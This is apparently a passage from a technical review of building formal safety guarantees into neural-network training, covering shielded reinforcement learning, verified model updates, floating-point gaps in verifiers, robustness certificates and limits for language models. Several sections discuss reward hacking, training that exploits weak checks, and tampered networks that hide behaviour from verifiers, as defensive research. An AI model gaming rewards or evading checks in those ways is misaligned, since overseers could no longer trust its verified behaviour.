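These designs need no loop because the proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The minimum of y and 0.8 is at most 0.8 for any y, so the property holds before training and after every update. Including the layer during training lets the other weights adapt to it, although a hard cap passes back no gradient while it is active.

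Projection suits requirements that a program can check from one input and its output, especially ranges and sets of linear inequalities. Either/or rules, like the one for traffic-sign groups, are harder because the projection layer has to choose which alternative to enforce. Robustness depends on the outputs for two inputs, so it needs limits on the weights instead. The rule about even and odd digits depends on the correct answer, which is known during training but not when the network is in use, so no output layer could enforce it.

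In a doctoral thesis, Francobaldi writes that methods for training networks to meet a given property are still limited to specific properties and architectures. The thesis proposes SMiLE (Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation), a framework that aims to enforce general properties on any neural network by combining learning with symbolic reasoning.

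## How can reinforcement learning be held to a property while it explores?

Developers can hold a reinforcement learner to a property by working out in advance which actions are safe and letting it choose only among those. The guarantee then applies from the first step of training, however bad the learner's network is. But it depends on a correct model of the environment, and it usually disappears if developers remove the restriction.

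A robot that learns by trial and error can do harm before there is a finished policy to verify. Learning can take millions of unsafe actions, according to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. Training in a simulator avoids the problem until the robot has to keep learning outside the simulator. Penalizing crashes in the reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the robot has to crash to receive the penalty, and if the penalty is too small, a dangerous shortcut may still be worth taking.

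### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield, the component that blocks a learner's unsafe actions. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and replace its chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Both versions need a precise safety requirement and a simplified model of how the environment can respond.

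To see how the calculation works, suppose a robot moves on a grid with two rows of four cells. The top row, A1 to A4, is a river bank. In the row below, B1 to B3 are river and B4 is a waterfall, which the robot must never enter. The robot can go left, right, up or down, and a move off the grid leaves it where it is. Every move works on the bank, but in the river the current may override any move and carry the robot one cell to the right.

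The calculation treats this as a game in which the environment always makes the worst response that the model allows. It starts with every cell except the waterfall, then repeatedly removes any cell where no action is certain to keep the robot within the remaining cells:

| Round | Cell removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B3 | Whatever the robot does, the current may carry it to B4 |
| 2 | B2 | Whatever the robot does, the current may carry it to B3 |
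| 3 | B1 | Whatever the robot does, the current may carry it to B2 |
| 4 | None | From every bank cell, some move keeps the robot on the bank |

The remaining cells, A1 to A4, are the *winning region*, the states from which the robot can avoid the waterfall forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the robot in this region. It therefore allows left, right and up on the bank but blocks down, even at A1, where stepping down would leave the robot three cells from the waterfall. A simpler rule that only forbade stepping into the waterfall would let the robot enter the river and drift until no action could save it.

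Alshiekh and colleagues use the same method to control the valve of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay at each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add six. Within these limits, the learner can look for the filling pattern that uses the least energy.

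The game for this tank has only 602 states. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, so it can be much smaller than the environment the learner sees. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could make a violation unavoidable.

### What a blocked action teaches the learner

Suppose the robot's goal is A4. At A3 it chooses "down", and the shield moves it right instead, so it reaches the goal. The learner now has to decide how to score "down".

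One option is to penalize the blocked action, which teaches the robot to avoid the river without ever falling in. The other is to give the blocked action the reward that its replacement earned, but then the robot has no reason to prefer "right" to "down". That does no harm while the shield is active, but if developers switch the shield off, the robot may step into the river at B3 and go over the waterfall.

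Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training in both cases. They point out that even with the penalty, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. The shield also limits what the robot experiences. Because the robot never enters the river, it never learns how to get out.

### Proven safe actions for an agent that sees images

In one of the two studies that Newcomb and Ochoa named as exceptions to late verification, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues set out to protect an agent that learns from images. Earlier methods of this kind took exact positions from the simulator's internal state, which a real robot doesn't have. Their system, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), works in three stages:

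1. **Proof.** The researchers describe the relevant motion and a set of permitted control choices in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous movement. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they prove that any controller limited to those choices stays safe for unlimited time. They then derive a test that a program can quickly apply to each action.
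2. **Perception.** An object detector finds the positions of dangerous objects. It learns from artificial pictures, made by pasting one image of each object onto a background at random places and angles.
3. **Training.** Before each action, a guard applies the test to the detected positions. If the action fails, the guard picks a safe one at random.

The agent itself learns from the whole image, so objects that matter only for the reward don't need a detector.

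For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the test checks whether it could still brake in time after the action. Suppose the vehicle has speed v, can choose a new acceleration a only every T seconds, and can brake at a rate B. The distance it needs is:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance travelled before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance after that decision. At 10 metres per second, with T = 0.5 seconds and B = 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 17.35 metres if it accelerates at 2 m/s² and 15 metres if it keeps its speed. If the gap is 16 metres after subtracting an allowance for perception errors, the guard allows the vehicle to keep its speed but not to accelerate.

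Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is also the algorithm inside VSRL. Each pair of figures gives PPO first and VSRL second, as the median of at least four runs:

| Task | Final reward | Unsafe actions during training |
|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 10.5 / 10.5 | 7,500 / 0 |
| Follow another car at a fixed distance | 529 / 967 | 13,983 / 0 |
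| Reach a goal without hitting obstacles | 0.233 / 0.228 | 3,733 / 0 |
| Clean up messes without hitting obstacles | −0.25 / −0.225 | 3,819 / 0 |

The guard prevented every unsafe action, and in the car-following task it nearly doubled the reward. The last two rows are weaker evidence of how safety affects reward, because both agents did poorly on those tasks.

The cleaning task was also meant to test *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, which the agent can clean up for more reward. But the unguarded agent ended with a negative reward, so there is little sign that it had learned to gain reward this way. The experiment shows that the guard prevented collisions, but it isn't a strong test of the guard against an agent with a real incentive to cause them.

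#### Why the guard chooses at random

Hunt and colleagues prove that if the underlying algorithm converges to the best policy, the guarded version converges to the best safe policy. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one helps the agent learn to avoid unsafe actions, because an unsafe choice is then worth, on average, the mean of the safe ones and can't be better than the best of them. In the grid world, choosing the unsafe action "down" at A3 would take the robot straight to its goal only one time in three, while "right" would do so every time.

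However, when all the safe actions are equally good, an unsafe choice earns the same reward as they do, so the reward doesn't discourage it. The "safe policy" in the theorem is the agent and its guard together, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent's network would be safe alone.

### A verified plan for several agents

The other exception deals with requirements that allow some risk. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, train three simulated robots to collect six flags in a building and then reach a goal. Cameras watch some of the passages, and a robot's chance of being detected depends on how it passes them. At one camera, the chance is 6% on a hidden route and 18% in direct view.

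A shield like the one for the river would block every watched passage. Instead, the researchers require the chance of capture to stay below 15% for the first robot and below 30% for each of the others. They also require the chance of losing all three to be at most 15%.

This kind of limit could also relax the river shield. If the current overrides half of the robot's moves, a robot that steps into B1 and keeps trying to climb out goes over the waterfall only if the current overrides it three times in a row, a 12.5% chance. With a 15% limit, the shield could allow one such trip but not two, because the combined risk would be about 23%.

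#### Checking the plan before the robots learn it

The full task has about 820 million states, too many to check directly. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore build a smaller model by merging states that are equivalent for the requirements and treating a sequence of moves as a single action. They prove that certain kinds of probabilistic requirement hold in the smaller model exactly when they hold in the original.

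They then generated 1,000 joint plans and checked them with Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance. Only one plan met all the limits on capture and the targets for reaching the goal and earning reward. The robots learned the detailed moves by trial and error, while a shield blocked any move that departed from the plan. A blocked robot stayed where it was and lost one point of reward.

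In the safety check, Storm calculated a 29.7% chance that cameras would catch the second robot, just below the limit. This calculation assumed that robots always passed cameras in direct view. After training, cameras caught the second robot in only 11.8% of test runs, presumably because it had learned less exposed routes.

#### How much the shield contributed

El Mqirmi and colleagues trained one set of robots with the plan but no shield, and another with neither. After training, they tested all three versions without a shield:

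| Result after training | Plan and shield | Plan only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 7.70 | 7.55 | 5.33 |
| All three robots reach the goal | 83.8% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Cameras catch robot 1 | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Cameras catch robot 2 | 11.8% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| Cameras catch robot 3 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Nearly all the extra reward came from the plan. The robots trained with neither also stayed within the safety limits, but the researchers say this was mainly because they didn't try to collect all the flags.

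The shield mattered more during training. Without it, robots that had the plan reached an "unsafe state" in 61% of episodes, but this isn't a capture rate, because the researchers count any departure from the plan as unsafe. Their test with randomly chosen moves, which resembles the start of training, is more informative. Without a shield, each robot's chance of capture was between 46% and 52%. With one, the chances were 0%, 10.4% and 7.4%, all within the limits.

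#### Can the shield come off?

El Mqirmi and colleagues say that the robots learn from the penalties which moves are unsafe, so the robots no longer need the shield after training. This conflicts with the warning from Alshiekh and colleagues that a penalty guarantees nothing about the final policy. El Mqirmi and colleagues tested the final policies from five training runs 10,000 times each, and on average the robots stayed within the limits. These tests are good evidence about ordinary runs, but they do not prove that the robots will always stay within the limits.

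The trained robots performed slightly below what the plan should have achieved. The researchers suggest that cameras rarely caught a robot during training, so the others had little chance to learn what to do afterwards. The robots might fail in such rare situations, where a shield would be most useful, so keeping it active seems wiser.

### Using proofs to guide the learning

In both studies, the proof stays the same while the agent learns. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch outlines a framework in which formal results also change the reward and the training. The framework builds on existing tools, but the paper reports no experiments.

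The first part is *reward shaping*, adding terms to the reward to guide learning. A guard's output is normally yes or no, but a formal model can also supply a safety margin. In the braking example, with a gap of 16 metres, keeping the same speed leaves a margin of 1 metre, while accelerating falls short by 1.35 metres. If the reward includes this margin, the agent learns before any collision that accelerating is dangerous. Mitsch notes that how developers rescale the margin can greatly affect learning.

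Like the penalties in earlier sections, a shaped reward doesn't guarantee safety. It is better used alongside a shield, which then has to intervene less often.

In the second part, a network verifier tries to prove that all the trained network's actions pass the guard's test. If it succeeds, the network needs no shield as long as the model of the environment is right. If it fails, developers can retrain the network using the counterexamples, or keep a shield for the regions where the network is unsafe. Retraining and checking again would make this a full training-verification loop.

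Learning can also help produce the safety proof. In one study that Newcomb and Ochoa summarise, researchers turn a value function, the agent's estimate of future reward, into a candidate barrier function. If a formal check confirms that the barrier function is valid, it can filter the agent's actions or serve as a certificate for the agent's policy.

#### A shield that changes with the policy

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which updates the protection as the agent learns. REVEL verifies a simpler symbolic policy to avoid verifying a neural network after every update.

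In REVEL, the agent acts through a neural network, and a verified symbolic policy takes over when the network's action might be unsafe. REVEL repeatedly improves the network by gradient descent, then searches for a new symbolic policy that imitates the improved agent and is still provably safe. This policy becomes the next backup. The backup can become less cautious over time because it picks up some of what the network has learned. The proof still relies on a model of the environment.

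### When the model or the detector is wrong

A shield can't protect against something its model rules out. Suppose a gust of wind blows the robot from the bank into the river. The model didn't include wind, and in the river no action is certain to be safe, so the guarantee no longer holds. The robot also has no experience of escaping, because the shield has always kept it on the bank.

Developers can at least try to detect such a mismatch. An earlier system by Fulton and Platzer used two monitors, one to check the agent's actions and another to check that the environment behaves as the model predicts. Hunt and colleagues use only the first. Mitsch suggests comparing safety margins in training with those in operation, since a difference could reveal unfamiliar conditions.

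VSRL's proof also assumes that every detected position is within a known distance of the true one. If the detector misses an obstacle, a small allowance for position errors won't help. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", but this one seems hard to meet with an outdoor camera. Their test images were simple graphics, whereas the TaxiNet network described earlier made position errors large enough to steer an aircraft off a simulated runway. Hunt and colleagues suggest applying tools from adversarial robustness to the detector as a next step.

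### When the shield is too cautious

A shield that interferes as little as its model permits can still block many actions if the model is crude. The river model includes only the possibility that the current will override a move, not its probability, so the shield bans the river even if this happens only once in a million moves. Allowing for perception errors makes a shield even more cautious. Mitsch objects more generally that shields restrict learning to actions engineers have already thought of and verified, which may exclude better ones.

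Having several agents can make this worse, because separate shields that don't coordinate may block each other's agents. Newcomb and Ochoa give this as the reason for Xiao, Lyu and Dolan's merging shields, mentioned earlier. A joint shield can coordinate the agents' moves.

Most of these shields are also built for one fixed requirement, so developers may have to compute a new shield when the requirement changes. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses this by using shields for requirements with adjustable parameters.

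## What can still break a guarantee gained during training?

A network can pass its final check and later lose the guarantee if someone updates its weights or if the deployed software rounds numbers differently from the verifier. Even at the time of the check, the guarantee can be worth less than it seems, because the network learned to exploit a weak check or because the property does not cover the danger that matters. Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy.

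### Updates that keep the property

Developers normally have to verify a model again after every update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing a *locally invariant domain* in advance. This is a connected region of weight space that contains the current weights and in which every model meets a given requirement. If an update keeps the weights inside the region, the updated model still meets the requirement and doesn't need another check.

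For example, suppose training the small network from earlier, y = w1·ReLU(x) + w2·ReLU(−x), ended with w1 = 0.6 and w2 = 0.7, so the property "y ≤ 0.8 for every x from −1 to 1" holds. It also holds for every pair of weights between 0 and 0.8, so that square of weights is a locally invariant domain. If fine-tuning proposes (0.5, 0.9), the developer replaces it with the nearest point in the square, (0.5, 0.8), and the property still holds.

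The guarantee doesn't depend on the data or the algorithm behind the update. Even malicious fine-tuning data can't push the weights out of the square as long as the developer applies this correction, but anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that US Food and Drug Administration guidelines for medical devices allow pre-planned updates if the maker can show beforehand that they are safe.

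Each new requirement shrinks the region. If the output at x = 1 must also be at least 0.3, then w1 has to stay between 0.3 and 0.8. A network that learns many tasks in turn must stay in the overlap of all their regions, which may be too small for the network to learn the next task.

#### Finding a useful region

The current weights alone form a valid region, but it permits no updates. The method therefore looks for the largest box it can certify, where a box sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. It applies interval arithmetic with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs. At x = 0.5, for example, if w1 ranges from 0 to 0.8, the output lies between 0 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Gradient steps then widen the box, with a penalty that grows whenever the worst case inside it breaks the requirement.

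The largest box was not the most useful one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the versions that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. The search seemed to be widening the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while leaving the important weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and stop it early.

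#### What the experiments guarantee

In the experiments, the requirement is a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task. This is a weaker property than "for every input in this set", and it needs an allowance for sampling error because the developer can only measure accuracy on a sample. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use gives an allowance of about 3.9 percentage points, so the developer has to certify about 94% accuracy on the sample to promise 90%. The formula assumes that the developer did not use the sample to choose the region.

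One test split the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each, which a small network learned one after another. In the hardest version, the network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far without being told which task an image came from. The method was about as accurate there as standard ways to reduce forgetting, most of which provide no guarantees. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, versus 16 for ordinary training and 70 for an earlier method with guarantees.

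The method limits how well the network can learn new tasks. In a two-task version of the same test, a network that had to stay inside the basic region reached 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a little data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free, although the results varied a lot between runs. The method is therefore most useful to developers who already know roughly what the next update is for.

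Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tried the method with language models, but left the models' own weights unchanged. The language model turned each text into a fixed list of numbers, and training changed only a single linear layer that used those numbers to detect hate speech or judge sentiment. The guarantees on the original task were far from trivial, and accuracy on the new task sometimes fell slightly. Interval bounds get looser with depth, so in a deep network the method may allow almost no change to the early layers.

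### When the deployed network rounds differently

Suppose training ends with both weights of the small network at 0.8. The property holds in exact arithmetic, but the nearest number to 0.8 that the common 32-bit format can store is about 0.800000012, so the output at x = 1 is slightly too high. Aiming for 0.79 instead would solve this.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can also change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

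Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, so their bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that these bounds can still miss the deployed network's output. A verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic can therefore be unsound for the deployed network, a problem that Cordeiro and colleagues call the implementation gap.

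These differences are usually tiny, but someone who tampers with a network can make them matter. Szász and colleagues produced altered digit classifiers that were right on 98.11% of test images in some computing environments and on 0.11% in others, with the same weights. They then ran eight verifiers on these networks. Every verifier detected the easiest of the altered networks, but every one missed a network that behaved differently at another numerical precision, and also the hardest of the networks that were sensitive to the order of operations. (The hidden behaviour of that last network didn't appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. A sound verifier would still have to account for it, since it is possible.)

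How much rounding matters probably depends on where the network came from. If developers trained it themselves and left a reasonable margin, rounding is unlikely to cause a serious violation. For a network from an untrusted source, though, a proof about the exact-arithmetic version may not hold for the deployed one. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

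The remedy is to include the deployment environment in the verification. If the environment always uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations, and the verifier follows all three, interval bounds are sound for the deployed network. Bounds from a training run on different hardware can't replace this check. Verification is much harder without a fixed order of operations. Szász and colleagues show that obvious rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always give safe bounds, and they offer no tool for the general problem. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error, as an alternative.

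### Can training learn to fool the verifier?

Training searches for weights that score well. If the score includes a check, the search may find weights that pass it for the wrong reason, as happens with reward hacking in language models. With a sound verifier and a fixed property, this can't happen:

1. A sound verifier returns "proven" only if the network with those weights has the property.
2. This is true for every possible set of weights, however the developer found them.
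3. Training affects only which weights the verifier examines.
4. Training therefore can't find weights that get a false "proven", because no such weights exist.

More optimisation doesn't weaken this argument. Training on a verifier's bounds can cost accuracy, but it can't make a "proven" verdict false.

A guarantee gained during training requires "proven" to be the only verdict that counts as a pass, because "no counterexample found" is just a test result. The property also has to stay fixed. In the Lyapunov examples, training could meet the Lyapunov conditions by shrinking the region they applied to until the proof was useless. Finally, the verifier has to be sound for the network that will actually run.

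#### Checks that training can get around

A network can easily avoid a penalty on sampled inputs while still violating the property on other inputs. As described earlier, a penalty at x = 0.5 misses the small network's violation at x = 1. The ordinary loss makes this worse because it pulls both weights to 1, the best fit to |x|, which produces the violation that the sample misses.

Unsound tools have a similar weakness. If a bug makes a verifier's bound too low for certain weights, gradient steps that lower the bound will tend to lead towards those weights. A bug that rarely affects ordinary networks could often affect networks trained on that tool's output.

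A model can be correctly proven to meet an incomplete specification and still be bad. For example, if both weights are zero, the small network satisfies "y ≤ 0.8" but outputs zero for every input. A better verifier wouldn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

#### Learned filters and proven limits

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compares a learned check with a mathematical one. It is a single-author preprint, so its results need some caution. The main test uses a 240-weight controller that steers a simulated robot past obstacles. Each proposed update changes the weights at random, and a filter checks whether the new controller is safe. Five types of classifier, trained on 300 labelled examples, wrongly accepted about 20% to 30% of the unsafe updates. A deeper classifier that got all its training examples right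 still accepted unsafe updates.

The mathematical filter uses a safety margin m and a limit L on how much the controller's behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. Any update smaller than m/L is safe. For the small network at (0.6, 0.7), the largest output is 0.7, so the margin is 0.1. L is 1, so any update with a total length below 0.1 preserves the property. This condition covers a much smaller region than the square, but it is very quick to check.

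In Scrivens's test, this filter accepted all 500 updates, and none were unsafe. But those updates were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. The filter would have accepted almost nothing at the classifiers' scale, so the comparison favors it less than it appears to. The filter also needs a true value for L. In a harder task where L was only an estimate, one run in five accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks.

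Scrivens also relies on a theorem that no classifier can keep its total risk finite while continuing to accept useful updates forever. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap in a way that prevents any filter from separating them. But if a fixed test decides which weights are safe, no set of weights is both safe and unsafe, so the assumption can hold only for a classifier that sees an incomplete summary of the weights. The measured errors are better evidence against learned filters than the theorem is.

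Some of Scrivens's other results illustrate the problem of incomplete specifications. In one run that fine-tuned a language model, a safety test with ten prompts rejected none of 42 checkpoints. In another run, a test with 50 prompts rejected 20 of 49. The mathematical filter can keep a model close to one that passed the test, but it can't make up for prompts the test leaves out.

#### Why the final check should be separate

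Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of bad models, and its mistakes are independent. If a training loop tries up to 1,000 bad models and stops at the first one that passes, the chance that a bad model gets through is over 99.99%. If the developer instead uses the check only once, on a bad model that has finished training, the chance is 1%. The check is equally good in both cases, but the loop gives it more chances to err.

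A sound verifier has an error rate of zero, however many models it examines, but its software may contain bugs, so it makes sense to run the final check with a different verifier from the one used in training. Developers should also keep some tests out of training and have a person review the property again, since both can reveal problems that the specification leaves out. If the model fails the final check and developers retrain it until it passes, that check has become part of the training loop. Its tests are no longer independent, and the developers need new ones.

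### A true guarantee about the wrong thing

People can also expect more from a correct proof than it provides. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) argues that this is a serious problem with robustness certificates, which guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size alters a classifier's answer.

Cullen and colleagues point out that the size of a certificate is a limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The current label may already be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be useless, yet it would get a certificate for every image. In experiments, researchers can ignore certificates for wrong answers because they know the right ones, but in a deployed system usually nobody does.

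An attacked image can have a robustness certificate too. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign until the classifier labels it "speed limit". If the altered picture is far enough from any picture the classifier labels differently, the classifier is provably robust around it. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input.

A large enough certificate shows that tampering did not change the label. If attackers can change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the certificate around the altered image covers changes of up to 8/255, then the original image lies within the certified range and must have the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate protects the label when the attackers' limit is known, so the main question is whether defenders can know that limit.

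#### Attackers who ignore the limit

Certificates also depend on how researchers measure the size of a change. Some limit its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, a limit of 1 allows an equal change of only 1/28, or about 0.036, in every pixel, so an attack that changes every pixel by 0.05 falls outside the certificate. Other certificates cover small changes to every pixel but not a large change to a single pixel. Neither kind is likely to cover a rotated image, and neither covers hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training.

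Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers, because they reveal where adversarial examples can't be and so narrow the search for them. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

More broadly, Cullen and colleagues worry about "security theater", where an organisation hears that its model has a guarantee and stops maintaining other defences. They consider the replies that partial protection is still better than none, and that this research is meant for specialists, who can leave ease of use and wider adoption for later. They accept that certificates can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead people who don't know the technical limits. They support this mostly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies can use a formal privacy guarantee as advertising.

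Cullen and colleagues' criticism applies best to robustness, which requires only that an answer stay the same. A property that forbids a particular wrong answer is less vulnerable to it. For example, ACAS Xu must not choose the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching, and a proof of this requirement rules out that mistake over the whole stated range. For robustness, Cullen and colleagues want certificates that match realistic attacks, such as a limited number of edits to a text, and want organisations to treat certificates as one part of a wider risk assessment.

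### A guarantee about the training run

An attacker who can alter the training data can influence the weights before anyone verifies them. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds this influence over a whole training run by computing limits on all the weights that training could have produced if up to n examples had been different.

Suppose w1 in the small network starts at 1, and a batch contains four examples whose losses have slopes of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 with respect to w1. The average slope is 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 an ordinary step lowers w1 to 0.95. If any one example might be missing, the average could be as high as 0.2 (without the −0.2) or as low as 0 (without the 0.4), so after the step w1 must lie between 0.9 and 1.

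At the next step, the slopes also become ranges, because they depend on w1. The method repeats the calculation until training ends, which gives a box containing every set of weights training could have reached. If this box lies inside the square of safe weights from earlier, the property holds no matter which example was missing.

The method also handles both small alterations to examples and complete replacements of them. An arbitrary new example could have an enormous slope, so for replacements the developer has to clip each example's slopes to between −κ and κ. Adding n new examples then changes the sum of the slopes by at most nκ. The guarantee applies only if the real training run uses the same clipping.

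These limits have uses beyond defending against attacks. A company asked to delete people's data could use the limits to check whether a prediction would have been the same without that data. They can also cap how much one person's data affects a prediction, which could let a privacy system add less random noise to its answers.

Sosnin and colleagues assume that the order of the examples, the starting weights and the training settings stay the same. With intervals, their method usually less than doubles the training time, but the limits can be very loose because it assumes the worst possible change for each weight separately. No single set of altered examples is likely to be the worst for every weight. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and they are weaker for classifiers with many classes. Mixed-integer programming can give tighter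 limits but takes far more computation.

The box always includes the weights that training produces from the unaltered data. If those weights already break the property, the proof fails however small the attacker's influence is.

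## How far does this reach large language models?

None of the verification methods described so far can prove that a current large language model is safe. The models are too big for the verifiers, and nobody has defined "safe" for open-ended text in a form that a verifier could check. Formal checks play a growing part in training language models to write proofs and programs, but they verify only the model's output.

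### Too big for the verifiers

Language models are transformers, networks in which each part of the input affects how the other parts are processed. Their calculations are harder to bound than those of a ReLU layer. For the 2026 verification competition, the α,β-CROWN team supplied two small transformers that classify images. Ladner and colleagues explain that the team made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. The two models have two or three layers and correctly label only about 60% of unaltered images.

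The table compares some of the competition's networks with a language model that is small by current standards. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained this model to write verified programs.

| Network | Parameters | What can vary in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | about 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence |
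| Image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values, each by up to 1/255 |
| Largest image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image |
| Tan's language model | about 7 billion | nobody has verified it |

Tan's model has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest competition network, which has 138 million, and over 90,000 times as many as the larger image transformer. The organisers entered the 138-million-parameter network in the competition, but that doesn't mean the tools proved much about it.

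Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, as noted earlier, but size can matter even when developers train a network to be easy to verify. For another competition benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with MTL-IBP, one of the certified training methods, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, widening the network raised its standard accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. The share of images that timed out rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. The extra timeouts outnumber the lost proofs, so the wider network may be just as robust and merely harder to verify. (At 8/255, widening made almost no difference to the timeouts.)

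A language model also runs many times to produce one answer. It generates a token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the input and runs again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. A proof about whole answers would have to follow the model through all these steps, the same difficulty that controllers pose.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, calls formal bounds on a network's behaviour an attractive defence against attacks but says strong bounds are hard to achieve for language models in practice. Ladner and colleagues cite a later preprint, *ZonoGPT* (September 2026), whose subtitle describes it as a step towards "verifying large GPT models".

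### No formal definition of safe text

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. The workshop participants couldn't find one concise definition of safety. Some meant that a system stays within certain states, such as a car that keeps to the speed limit. Others meant resistance to attackers, or the effect on the people who use the system. They agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs care.

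*Science of Safe AI* also notes that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties, which depend on what an input or output means, because they usually have no mathematical formula. One example is "the answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon", which depends on who reads the answer and what they already know.

The properties of text that are easiest to specify often don't require verifying the model. For example, a developer can enforce "the answer never contains this password" with a few lines of ordinary code that search each answer before anyone sees it, much like the output layers described earlier.

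The competition's text classifier shows another way to get a formal property. One version has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical questions. The researchers took each relevant sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used an existing language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The property is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

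This is a precise property of a very small network, and the verifier never examines the language model that produces the numbers. A new phrasing of the same question might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Still, the classifier could be useful for screening messages before they reach a larger model, as its developers suggest.

#### What law shows about specifications

Lawyers have long written rules for situations they can't foresee. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, discuss the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. They say there may be no single correct way to write the law in formal language for such questions.

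Heydari and Leowald propose a legal AI system that offers two levels of guarantee. For questions with a definite answer, such as when a filing deadline expires, it would prove that the answer follows from the formalised rules. For questions that need judgement, it would check only the structure of the argument. For example, a verifier could confirm that an argument about competing rights covers every affected right, but not that each right gets the proper weight.

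Similar checks might work for some uses of language models outside law, but they depend on an accurate translation into formal language. Heydari and Leowald would have a language model translate the statutes and a verifier check the result for errors such as conflicting rules. A check for conflicts won't catch a translation that is consistent but wrong, such as one that gives a 30-day deadline as 20 days.

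### Proofs about a model and proofs about its outputs

Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that sorts a list, and the model supplies both the program and a proof that it works. A proof checker then formally verifies that the program sorts every one of the infinitely many possible lists. This proof does not establish how the model will respond to the next request.

| | Verifying the model | Verifying an output |
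|---|---|---|
| What the checker examines | The network's weights | One program or proof |
| What the result covers | Every prompt in a stated set | Every input to that program, or one theorem |
| What makes it hard | The size of the network and the range of prompts | The complexity of the program or theorem |
| What happens after an update to the model | The developer needs a new proof | The old proof still holds |

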